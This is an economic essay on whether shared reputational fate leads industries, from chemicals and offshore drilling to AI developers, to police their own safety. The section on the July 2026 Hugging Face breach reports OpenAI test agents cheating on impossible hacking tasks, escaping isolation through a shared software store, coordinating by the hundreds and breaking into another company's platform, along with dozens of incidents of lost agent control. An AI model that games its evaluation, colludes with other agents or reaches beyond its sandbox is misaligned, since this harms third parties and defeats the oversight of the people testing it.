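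Barnett and King tested whether the change happened because people were forgetting Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain it. The benefit also remained when they controlled for conditions in each year. But they studied one programme in one industry, and something else that changed around 1990 could have contributed.

### Whether members became safer

King and Lenox tested whether members also cleaned up their plants. They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

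Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members therefore had more room to improve, but they did not catch up. After 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of improvement by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it.

It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' reduction of pollution than that it made their performance worse. Members made slower progress relative to their industry, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself in other years. That comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly.

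#### How spillovers could shrink without safer plants

Both findings can be true if the programme mainly reassured people. Its first code covered dealing with the public, and members gave thousands of plant tours while the association spent millions on advertising. The association also upgraded an emergency centre that put firefighters in touch with chemical experts. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he had lost his fears, though he still expected accidents. Neighbours who know a plant this well learn little new from an accident there, so they have less reason to worry about other plants. Barnett and King favour this explanation, but they did not measure the outreach.

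Firms can reduce their shared losses without reducing accidents, which is a serious problem for the shared-fate argument. In the six-firm model, suppose a publicity campaign reduces the spillover from $4 billion to $2 billion per rival. An accident then costs the industry $15 billion instead of $25 billion, so the industry's expected loss from one firm's safety cut falls from $250 million to $150 million. The cut still saves that firm $200 million, so the firms as a group would no longer want inspectors, even though accidents would be just as likely and just as harmful to the public.

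In the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King calls Responsible Care a financial success but worries that programmes like it may receive "undue credence" from regulators and the public.

#### Accidents may have fallen even though pollution did not

Pollution is an imperfect measure of safety, and a later study of accidents is more favourable to the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But companies with dangerous plants may have been more likely to join, so the programme could have reduced accidents despite these raw figures.

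To separate the two effects, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the fact that some companies were already legally required to cut certain air pollutants. The programme's pollution code cost these companies little extra, so they were more likely to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the legal duty had no direct effect on accidents, so it can be used to isolate the effect of membership. By this method, Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 members' plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

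The larger estimate is hard to accept. Their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* shows that it implies members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. The estimate is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and they found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Responsible Care probably made plants somewhat safer, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

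The same two researchers confirmed in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) that members did badly on pollution, estimating that their plants released 15.9 percent more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. They explain the difference between accidents and pollution by what each improvement was worth to a company. Preventing accidents mostly took managers' attention, and it reduced the company's own liability and insurance costs. Cutting pollution took expensive equipment, and companies gained little from it because the law left several of the pollutants unregulated.

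If they are right, shared fate contributed less to safety than it first appears. A company that avoids an explosion saves money whatever happens to its rivals. Responsible Care may have worked mainly by reminding executives of this, since they had to sign a yearly report and face their peers at regional meetings. The program seems to have done little where its goals conflicted with a company's own interest.

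After King and Lenox published their results, the association changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a system for disciplining members. King thought the changes helped, and reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that members became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that compulsory certification, which began in 2005, had no statistically significant effect on accidents.

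| Study | Plants or companies | Outcome | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and King | 735 companies, 1980–2000 | Rivals' share prices after an accident | Spillover fell from 1.1 percent to almost nothing |
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions | Members improved no faster than others, and perhaps more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Toxic emissions | 15.9 percent higher at members' plants |
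| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Serious accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants a year |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Accidents after compulsory certification | No significant change |

The certification result is a reason to doubt that outside auditors are enough. Certifiers can confirm that a company has a safety procedure without finding out whether the procedure prevents accidents. The procedural audits in Google's plan have the same weakness. But serious accidents are rare, so certification could have had a modest effect that the study missed.

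### Why members stayed

If outsiders enjoyed the benefit too, members had a reason to leave. Lenox examined why companies stayed in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006), using ten years of data on the chemical industry. The evidence suggested that they stayed to keep alive a programme that helped the whole industry, rather than for an advantage that only members received.

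King and Lenox found that the companies most likely to join the chemical industry's self-regulation program were large, well known and focused on chemicals, and these had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. This fits Olson's point that a large member may gain enough from a shared good to pay for it while others free ride. Chemical companies also buy heavily from one another, so a big customer can press its suppliers to comply, though Barnett and King note that the evidence for this is only a few anecdotes.

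Responsible Care therefore shows that an industry of many firms can sustain a voluntary programme. But the programme required little of companies that did not want to change, so its survival is weaker evidence that firms would stay in a body that could impose the $300 million penalty needed in the six-firm model, and weaker still for a body that could impose the billions needed in a race.

### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

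Oil companies knew about shared fate long before BP's disaster. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, an executive at Amoco, a rival, complained of having to live with "the sins of our brothers". In April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. The government then suspended deepwater drilling by every company. Insurance premiums rose by up to 25 percent for shallow-water rigs and 50 percent for deepwater rigs, according to early reports. The disaster affected other companies through regulators and insurers rather than customers, since motorists still needed fuel.

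The other companies' first response was to distance themselves from BP. The heads of ExxonMobil and of Shell's American business said they would not have drilled the well as BP did, according to ICIS, a chemicals trade publisher. When the presidential commission on the spill published its findings, the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute (API), accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" over one accident, as Van Ryan (2011) reports in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*. A company that persuades outsiders it is different no longer shares its rivals' fate, so it has less reason to inspect them.

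#### What the commission wanted

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling thought oil companies had the money and the motive to copy INPO. The government also had strong leverage, because it owns the oil under the outer continental shelf and could refuse to lease drilling sites to companies that did not take part.

The commission saw several obstacles besides the variety of the industry's technology. Oil companies range from global giants to small independents and compete with one another. An inspector on loan from a rival might learn trade secrets, and executives feared that joint safety work would expose them to antitrust claims. Inspectors might also disagree about good practice because, as the Oil & Gas Journal pointed out, there can be more than one right way to drill a well. The commission still wanted an industry safety institute that would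 borrow experts from member companies, protect confidential information and inspect the riskiest operations first.

The commission insisted that API should not run the institute. API wrote technical standards that the government often turned into regulations, but it also lobbied against rules that would cost its members money. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could easily meet. API had also opposed for years a federal rule requiring every operator to have a complete safety management system, although many of the same companies already worked under such systems in the North Sea.

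According to Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010), the commission's staff wanted the institute to be able to reward and punish companies, with a strong federal regulator alongside it. Some commissioners thought the government might have to make membership a condition of drilling in risky areas.

#### What the industry built instead

In March 2011, API's board approved a Center for Offshore Safety. McIntyre's *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry* (2011) reports that it would belong to API's standards and certification arm, which had its own funding and outside accreditation. SourceWatch's *Center for offshore safety* adds that API and its members paid for the Center, and that its executive director had previously spent 40 years at Shell. The companies had accepted a safety body but not the separation from API that the commission considered essential. Years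 later, the National Academies' *Sustaining strong safety culture for offshore oil and gas operations* still called for an independent organisation and suggested making the Center independent of API.

The companies acted much faster to limit the damage from another blowout. In July 2010, three months after the blowout, four of the largest announced the Marine Well Containment Company and committed $1 billion to equipment that could capture up to 100,000 barrels a day from a damaged well. This was a useful response to a shared danger, and it did not require any company to inspect or punish a competitor. Like the chemical companies' public outreach, it reduced the harm that another accident would do to the industry but did not reduce the chance of one.

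Even that kind of cooperation can fade. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the industry set up a joint response organisation and promised to fund research into better equipment. According to the commission, "those commitments were soon forgotten as memories dimmed". It feared that the same would happen to the new containment company.

Congress also considered making careless operators pay more of the cost themselves. The law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, excluding cleanup costs and cases of gross negligence or rule-breaking. Proposals to raise the cap to as much as $10 billion stalled when smaller operators said they could not afford the insurance. BP could pay tens of billions of dollars, but few of its competitors could have. The firms least able to pay for a disaster can therefore be the strongest opponents of a law that would make them pay, which is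 also a problem for liability proposals like Friedman's.

### How much depended on government

None of these industries clearly became safer through shared fate alone. The best candidate is the fall in accidents under Responsible Care, but those plants already faced federal safety inspectors, lawsuits and insurance bills. This doesn't prove that shared fate could never be enough, because governments regulate almost every dangerous industry and there are few chances to see what firms would do without a regulator.

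Comparing Responsible Care with INPO suggests what else is needed. Both followed a disaster that frightened the whole industry, and both relied heavily on peer pressure. But INPO inspected its members and could report them to an agency with the power to close a plant, as happened at Peach Bottom. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. The nuclear industry also had fewer firms and much less competition, so the comparison cannot show that penalties alone made the difference.

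In offshore drilling, the regulator's influence is easier to see. From 2004 to 2009, workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both, with similar equipment and the same reputations to protect. The commission attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. Britain began requiring operators to show how they would control their risks soon after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The United States made safety management systems compulsory only in the autumn of 2010, a few months after Macondo. API had not accepted that rule in the two decades after *Exxon Valdez*, despite the threat of another disaster that would hurt the whole industry.

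The electric utilities behaved differently when the government was less involved. They opposed federal and state rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, and relied on their own voluntary plan. The Environmental Protection Agency then held off regulating the waste. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected. The utility was thus subject to demanding peer inspection backed by a federal agency at its nuclear plants, but only to a voluntary plan without that backing for its coal ash. However, coal ash never threatened the industry's survival as a reactor accident did.

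Civil aviation is a more encouraging case. In the 1950s, only 20 percent of Americans were willing to fly, and Boeing knew it could not sell many airliners until that changed. It worked closely with the Federal Aviation Administration, which lets some engineers employed by manufacturers approve technical data on its behalf. Between 1955 and 1991, the number of flights grew at least tenfold, yet major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five. Jets were replacing propeller aircraft during this period, so an industry can become safer even as its technology changes. But the commission praised the arrangement before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had been hurrying to match a new Airbus. Congress responded to the crashes by tightening the agency's control over the company engineers who act for it.

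## Whether an accident at one AI developer harms the others

In the nuclear, chemical and oil industries, one company's disaster hurt the rest because outsiders treated all the companies alike. AI developers have not had a disaster on that scale, but they had several smaller failures in 2026. Governments sometimes reacted against the whole industry, but lawsuits mostly targeted the company at fault, and business customers hardly reacted.

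### How rivals could lose, and how they could gain

Regulation is the most direct way for harm to spread. After an accident, a government can restrict a whole class of AI models, including those of developers that did nothing wrong. A loss of public trust harms other developers more slowly, as customers put off buying any AI product and voters turn against the industry.

Liability and insurance can also spread harm. If a court holds one developer responsible for the actions of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction), people harmed by another developer's agents will find it easier to sue. Insurers that have just paid a large claim may charge every developer more or stop covering them. Lastly, an accident can physically damage rivals. An agent that disabled a power grid or a cloud provider would also cut off rivals that rely on it, and in the worst case a catastrophe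 would kill their staff and customers along with everyone else.

But customers may also move to a rival that looks safer. Suppose businesses spend $100 billion a year on AI, $40 billion of it with one developer. After that developer has an accident, they cut their spending with every developer by 5 percent and move another $6 billion from that developer to its rivals.

| | Before the accident | After the 5 percent cut | After customers also switch |
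|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible developer** | $40 billion | $38 billion | $32 billion |
| **Its rivals** | $60 billion | $57 billion | $63 billion |
| **Total** | $100 billion | $95 billion | $95 billion |

The rivals end up $3 billion better off even though the accident shrank the market, so they would have no commercial reason to prevent it. If customers moved less than $3 billion of business to them, the rivals would lose money and would have a commercial reason to prevent the accident.

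### An AI Three Mile Island

Trout argued in 2025 that the developers share a reputation, but only for some kinds of accident. Customers can judge everyday faults because public benchmarks measure how often each model makes things up and reviewers report unreliable code, so a developer that fixes these problems wins customers. Business buyers find it harder to predict how a widely deployed system will behave, but insurers have begun to cover its failures, which helps buyers tell good products from bad.

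Rare catastrophes are different, because a developer gains little competitive advantage by preventing something that has never happened. Trout had no AI disaster to study, so he relied mainly on nuclear power, where major accidents turned people against the industry even in other countries. He thinks an AI disaster could similarly cause an "AI winter", in which the industry shrinks or collapses and the public loses the benefits of AI for a generation.

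Because AI developers share a reputation, a careless one can free ride on the trust that more careful ones have earned. Trout expects developers to be strongly tempted to do this because they compete so hard.

He adds a problem that would remain even if every developer cared only about the public good. Each must judge whether its new system is safe, and one wrong judgment could cause a disaster. If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent among three developers and 34 percent among eight. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing what they know before anyone releases a system.

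But a shared reputation can also make rivals secretive. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing details about both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, other nuclear plant owners then pressed the two companies to settle. Their effort to protect the industry's reputation is consistent with the shared-fate argument, but they did it by keeping information from the public.

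Trout also gives a reason the developers might not suffer together. If the government comes to see AI as essential to the economy or national security, it may rescue the industry after a disaster. He notes that people who expect a rescue should be less confident of a regulatory backlash, and vice versa.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI is useful throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow technology, and that AI develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be instructive even where the technologies differ. For shared reputation, AI's many uses are probably the most important difference, because people who blamed every reactor for one meltdown may not blame a coding tool for what a companion chatbot did.

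### The breach of Hugging Face

The best test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after two of its staff and a Redwood Research scientist worked at OpenAI for six days.

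OpenAI was testing its models on hacking exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, beginning on July 11. They seem to have been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

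The attack did little direct damage. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had gained access to five customer datasets but had not affected any other models or datasets that its customers used. Because so many developers use the platform, the attack could have hurt the industry much more.

Most of the direct consequences fell on OpenAI. Hugging Face asked it for full records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing. As of July 27, OpenAI had agreed to neither (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing its models without adequate safeguards.

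The suit names only OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations and impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and new restrictions on testing would probably cost OpenAI far more.

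The suit could still hurt OpenAI's rivals if the courts accept Bonta's argument that inadequate safeguards make a developer a "public nuisance", since other states could use the same argument against them. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Union Carbide's chairman also called Bhopal an industry issue, but a company in trouble has good reason to say this whether or not it is true.

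Outsiders are right to treat bad news about one AI developer as a warning about the others if the developers share a weakness, and there is some evidence that they do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) treats the escape as a problem for AI labs in general, none of which can now guarantee that its agents will stay inside their testing environments. By early August, SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* also discussed an incident at Anthropic.

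#### How rivals responded

The developers most worried about new rules were the makers of open-weight models, though they had nothing to do with the breach. Their models were three to six months behind the best closed ones, and users can sometimes remove their safeguards. Perrigo (2026) describes their response in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Three days after OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21, dozens of companies published a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed it, and Google and OpenAI signed later. The following Monday, many of the same companies announced an alliance, led by Nvidia, to develop open-source cyber defence tools.

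This is good evidence that the companies feared a spillover, but weaker evidence that the breach caused one. The day before OpenAI's disclosure, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. The companies responded by lobbying and building defences, much as the oil companies did after Deepwater Horizon. Neither the letter nor the alliance gave anyone the power to inspect OpenAI.

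Some rivals may have gained. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to detect the intrusion after a closed model refused to help, and Nvidia cited this to argue for open models. Anthropic stayed out of both efforts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban, but he called for government testing of every model above a certain level of ability, open or closed, which would include Anthropic's own.

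Google and Hassabis had both published plans for a common standards body before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach did not start the developers' planning either. It may have made the September plan more urgent, but the companies had already been negotiating with a government that wanted more control over their models.

### Whether customers left OpenAI

If the breach frightened OpenAI's customers, data from Ramp, an expense-management company, should show it. Ramp tracks AI spending at more than 70,000 American organisations, many of them in technology, but its data leave out companies that use other expense-management systems.

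Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI before the breach. In April, 34.4 percent of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* shows Anthropic's share rising 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5 percent. But customers heard about the breach only in the last third of July, so August is a better test of its effect. Anthropic gained just 0.34 points that month, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

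OpenAI's share was about 40 percent in July and 40.6 percent in October. Kharazian (2026), Ramp's economist, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that Anthropic's share had reached 44.8 percent by October. But businesses' spending on AI usage grew faster at OpenAI that month, by 2.1 percent compared with 0.5 percent at Anthropic. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI grew fastest in October, with its share rising 2.2 points to 6.3 percent.

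These movements have ordinary commercial explanations. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Kharazian credited OpenAI's summer growth to products that appealed to software developers. He thought the price of Anthropic's Fable model and its strict data-storage terms had held Anthropic back. Anthropic had also been stricter about discounts than OpenAI, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*.

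Companies that build their own AI agents had more reason than other customers to worry about runaway agents, but they kept using OpenAI. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) describes an August survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for running agents. More chose OpenAI (53) than any other developer, including Google (39) and Anthropic (18). OpenAI might have done even better without the breach.

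Customers might instead have lost confidence in every developer. The share of businesses paying for any AI rose from just over 50 percent in March to nearly 56 percent in July, or almost 1.5 points a month. By October it had reached 56.8 percent, a rise of only about 0.3 points a month. A loss of trust could have caused the slowdown, but so could having fewer potential customers left. Kharazian points out that heavy spending on AI is concentrated in technology, finance and technical services.

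There is therefore no clear sign that OpenAI's rivals lost or gained much business because of the breach. They had little commercial reason to wish they had prevented it.

### Export controls without an accident

In June, government action against one developer spread to another. Thomas writes that after the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6.

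OpenAI's loss was real but brief, and the two companies do not seem to have lost many customers to cheaper Chinese models in the meantime. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible effect on either company's adoption. By late August, Nolan (2026) was reporting that *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, but price is probably a large part of the reason.

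These events also show that a shared fate may not lead to self-policing. The controls seem to have been a response to what Fable 5 could do, not to carelessness at Anthropic. OpenAI therefore could not have avoided the pressure by making Anthropic follow better safety procedures. It would have had to persuade Anthropic not to release such a capable model, or persuade officials to treat the two companies differently.

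### Lawsuits, the Medicare breach and Character.AI

Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT in June, and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI has said it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. If new laws result, its rivals will have to obey them too. Until then, OpenAI has to defend these suits itself, and its rivals can learn from them without paying to defend them.

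Australia's reaction to another OpenAI incident could affect more companies. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". New rules would probably apply to other developers too, so the breach could plausibly harm them through regulation. But the crackdown is only planned and has not yet harmed OpenAI's rivals, and the government may still direct it mainly at OpenAI.

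Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, announced its bankruptcy on October 12. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the lawsuits the company had faced over the deaths of underage users. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

Lawsuits and a bad reputation can therefore ruin an AI company without obviously harming the larger developers. In the month of the bankruptcy, the share of businesses paying for AI rose by one percentage point. But that is little evidence of how parents and teenagers reacted, and other makers of chatbot companions may well face more lawsuits and stricter rules. The public may link companies that offer the same kind of product more readily than it links all AI developers.

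### A catastrophe that would destroy everyone

If an AI system killed everyone, all the developers would be destroyed together. None could gain customers from the disaster or persuade the public that it was different from the developer responsible. Because they would share this fate completely, one might expect the companies to be very careful.

The leaders of AI developers do talk about the danger. Trout notes that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out" for everyone. Both went on building more powerful models, though the danger may have made them more careful.

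One reason is that most of the loss would fall on the public. Suppose there are six developers, each worth $500 billion, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them and do $20 trillion of harm to everyone else. (Any figure for such a loss is arbitrary, and this one is far too low for human extinction.) One developer can save $200 million by cutting safety work, which raises the chance of the catastrophe by one in 10,000. Its own expected loss is only $50 million, so it cuts the safety work.

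The six developers together expect to lose $300 million from a cut that saves $200 million, so they would want to stop it. A shared catastrophe can therefore give rivals a reason to police one another. But if the cut saved $400 million, the developers as a group would allow it, even though the public would expect to lose $2 billion, five times the saving.

This arithmetic leaves out the executives' own lives and families, which may matter to them more than the value of their shares. But the danger can only influence executives who believe in it. One who puts the added risk at one in a billion instead of one in 10,000 will see almost nothing to lose, and no past catastrophe can prove that estimate wrong. An executive who expects a competitor to cause the catastrophe anyway may also think holding back would achieve little.

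A catastrophe that kills everyone also leaves no one to learn from it. The nuclear utilities created INPO after an accident that frightened them but left nearly all of them in business. Lawsuits, higher premiums and lost customers also come only after an accident, and they work by making the surviving companies more careful. To prevent the worst disasters, developers would have to act on a warning, such as a smaller accident or a convincing test. The Hugging Face breach was such a warning, and the rivals' first joint response was to lobby against a ban.

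### What an event study of AI would need

Share prices would be the best way to measure the losses, as they were in the chemical industry. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in August. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did, but they have many other businesses. If AI models make up a fifth of a company's value and an accident at another developer reduces the value of that part by 1 percent, the shares should fall by only 0.2 percent. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, so an accident at OpenAI would hurt it as an owner even if it gained as a competitor.

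When more AI developers are publicly traded, investors will probably react quickly to the prospect of new rules. Kharazian writes that Musk's relationship with the Trump administration led investors to mark down SpaceXAI after the Democrats won the November midterm elections.

Researchers would also need many incidents. If a developer's shares typically move 2 percent a day for unrelated reasons, those movements would typically amount to about 4.5 percent over five days, which would hide a spillover of 1 percent. To measure the average spillover with a standard error of half a percentage point, researchers would need about 80 independent incidents. Observing several rivals after each incident would help less than it seems, because AI companies' shares tend to move together.

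OpenAI alone may have had that many, but researchers can use only those the public knows about. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed just 27 of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. Researchers would also have to date each incident from its disclosure, since investors could not have reacted to the Medicare breach in June if nobody told them until September.

Voluntary disclosure can also make the most open developer look like the most dangerous one. METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and says this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. A legal duty to report incidents by a fixed deadline would let researchers compare developers more fairly.

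A study would have to separate the effect of the incidents on share prices from the effect of other news. If it covered the five days around July 21, it would also pick up the market's reaction to the July 20 report that the government might ban Chinese models. Either story could have moved the shares of an American rival.

While the largest developers remain private, researchers could use customer records. They would need weekly spending on each developer to see whether customers switched and whether total spending fell. They could also compare companies that run agents on their own systems with companies that only use chatbots, since the Hugging Face breach should have worried the first group more. To find out whether the public loses trust in one company or all of them, pollsters would have to ask about each developer by name, before and after an incident.

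Even then, the effects of small incidents may not predict those of a large one, since chemical companies lost much more from one another's ordinary accidents after Bhopal than before it. AI developers could likewise be almost unaffected by one another's failures until the first disaster, and then be harmed by every later failure.

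## Whether a small number of developers helps or hinders enforcement

Even if an accident at one AI developer would hurt the others, the developers would still have to agree on safety rules and punish any company that broke them. A small group usually finds it easier to agree on rules but harder to punish a member that breaks them.

### Why few members might be better

Agreement quickly gets harder as a group grows. Suppose each company has a 90 percent chance of accepting a set of rules, whatever the others decide. The chance that all of them accept is 73 percent with three companies, 28 percent with twelve, and 6 percent with twenty-six, the number of utilities in INPO around 2010. Small groups are also easier to watch. INPO had about 400 employees to cover 66 sites, or about six per site, while a staff of the same size could have more than 130 people for each of three AI developers. Olson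 also pointed out that each member of a small group gets a larger share of what the group achieves.

Economists who have studied voluntary pollution control also expect it to work better in small groups. Walker (2001), in *An Institutional Analysis of Environmental Self-Regulation*, applied Olson's theory and concluded that such programmes should succeed in industries with few firms, or where members get a separate reward for taking part. Garvie (1997), in *Self-Regulation of Pollution*, reached a similar conclusion from a model in which customers pay more for goods from a cleaner industry. A firm in a concentrated industry can gain from that higher price, while a firm that must accept the market price gains nothing by cleaning up. Firms control more pollution if their trade association sets the same level of control for all of them, because none can then free ride. But the model assumes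 that every firm obeys the association, so it explains why a few firms might want a common rule but not how they would enforce it.

### Why many members might be better

INPO's inspections show how a larger membership can help. INPO could borrow inspectors from utilities that hardly competed with the plant they were inspecting. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lent engineers to inspect one another, every inspector would work for a direct competitor, and a harsh inspector could expect the criticised company to inspect their employer soon afterwards.

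A small body could hire neutral people instead. According to 李's article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the planners of the Standards Authority had discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, for its leadership and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as a scientific adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on their list.

INPO could also tell its members about a problem at one plant without naming the plant. In a group of three, a company that reads an anonymous incident report and knows it was not responsible can narrow the source to the other two. Grades also mean less in a group this small, because one company always comes last even if all three are excellent, and the ranking will not change if all three become careless together.

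A large body can also survive losing a member. INPO's $99 million budget came to less than $4 million per utility on average, so it could have withstood a departure or two. If one member left a body with three equal contributors, the body would lose a third of its money and its access to one of the companies it most needed to watch. Each member would know this and could threaten to leave whenever the inspectors became troublesome. A larger group of firms may also have more to lose in total from one firm's carelessness, which is why enforcement was worthwhile in the model with six firms but not with three.

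| Body | Members | What keeps members from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | 26 utilities around 2010 | Insurance and the nuclear regulator |
| FINRA | More than 3,000 brokerage firms | The law |
| Thomas's proposed SRO | Perhaps a dozen developers | The law |
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 companies | Only the benefits of membership |
| Standards Authority | 3 founders | Only the benefits of membership, as far as is known |

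FINRA has more than a hundred times as many members as INPO, yet both can discipline their members. A member of either would find it hard or impossible to leave and stay in business, which probably matters more than the number of members.

Thomas accepts that a dozen AI developers would each have "outsized political and cultural influence" over the body he proposes. He would counter this with independent board members and whistleblower protections, and he also thinks a dozen companies are easier to oversee than thousands. This reply works well for his own plan, in which a government supervisor can punish a developer that its peers have excused. It works less well for the Standards Authority, where only the peers could act.

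### What three companies could do to one of their own

Without legal backing, the Standards Authority could do little more than expel an offender, which would do the company little harm unless customers, insurers or officials cared about the expulsion.

The six-firm model required a penalty of $4.3 billion in a race. For expulsion to match that, a developer with annual sales of $40 billion would have to lose more than a tenth of those sales, and considerably more if only lost profit counts. Customers probably would not react that strongly to a dispute within a standards body, given that OpenAI's business customers hardly reacted when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

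The founders could create a larger penalty if each deposited, for example, $5 billion with an independent trustee and agreed to forfeit some of it for breaking a rule. The forfeited money should not go to the other members, because if two rivals split $4.3 billion, each would gain more than $2 billion from a guilty verdict. Even without that payment, both would benefit from holding back a competitor, so somebody outside the group would have to judge the case.

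If the offender left, the other two would have to decide whether to stay careful. In the model's race, a firm that cuts safety alone takes $2 billion in expected winnings from its rivals. That is $1 billion each if there are two rivals, but $80 million each if there are twenty-five. Members of a small group therefore have much more reason to stop a firm from cutting safety, but also much more reason to copy it if they can't, and a single departure could end the arrangement.

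The three developers might also settle for equal treatment instead of safety. In this example, the cheat's head start hurts a rival most, and a rule that let all three skip the same safety measure would remove that head start.

### The companies outside

李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers will probably fall outside the Standards Authority's first evaluations. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough, by criteria that the Authority would write. Its founders have not decided who may join. In April, Thomas described Elon Musk's xAI, also known as SpaceXAI, as the only major frontier lab outside the Frontier Model Forum.

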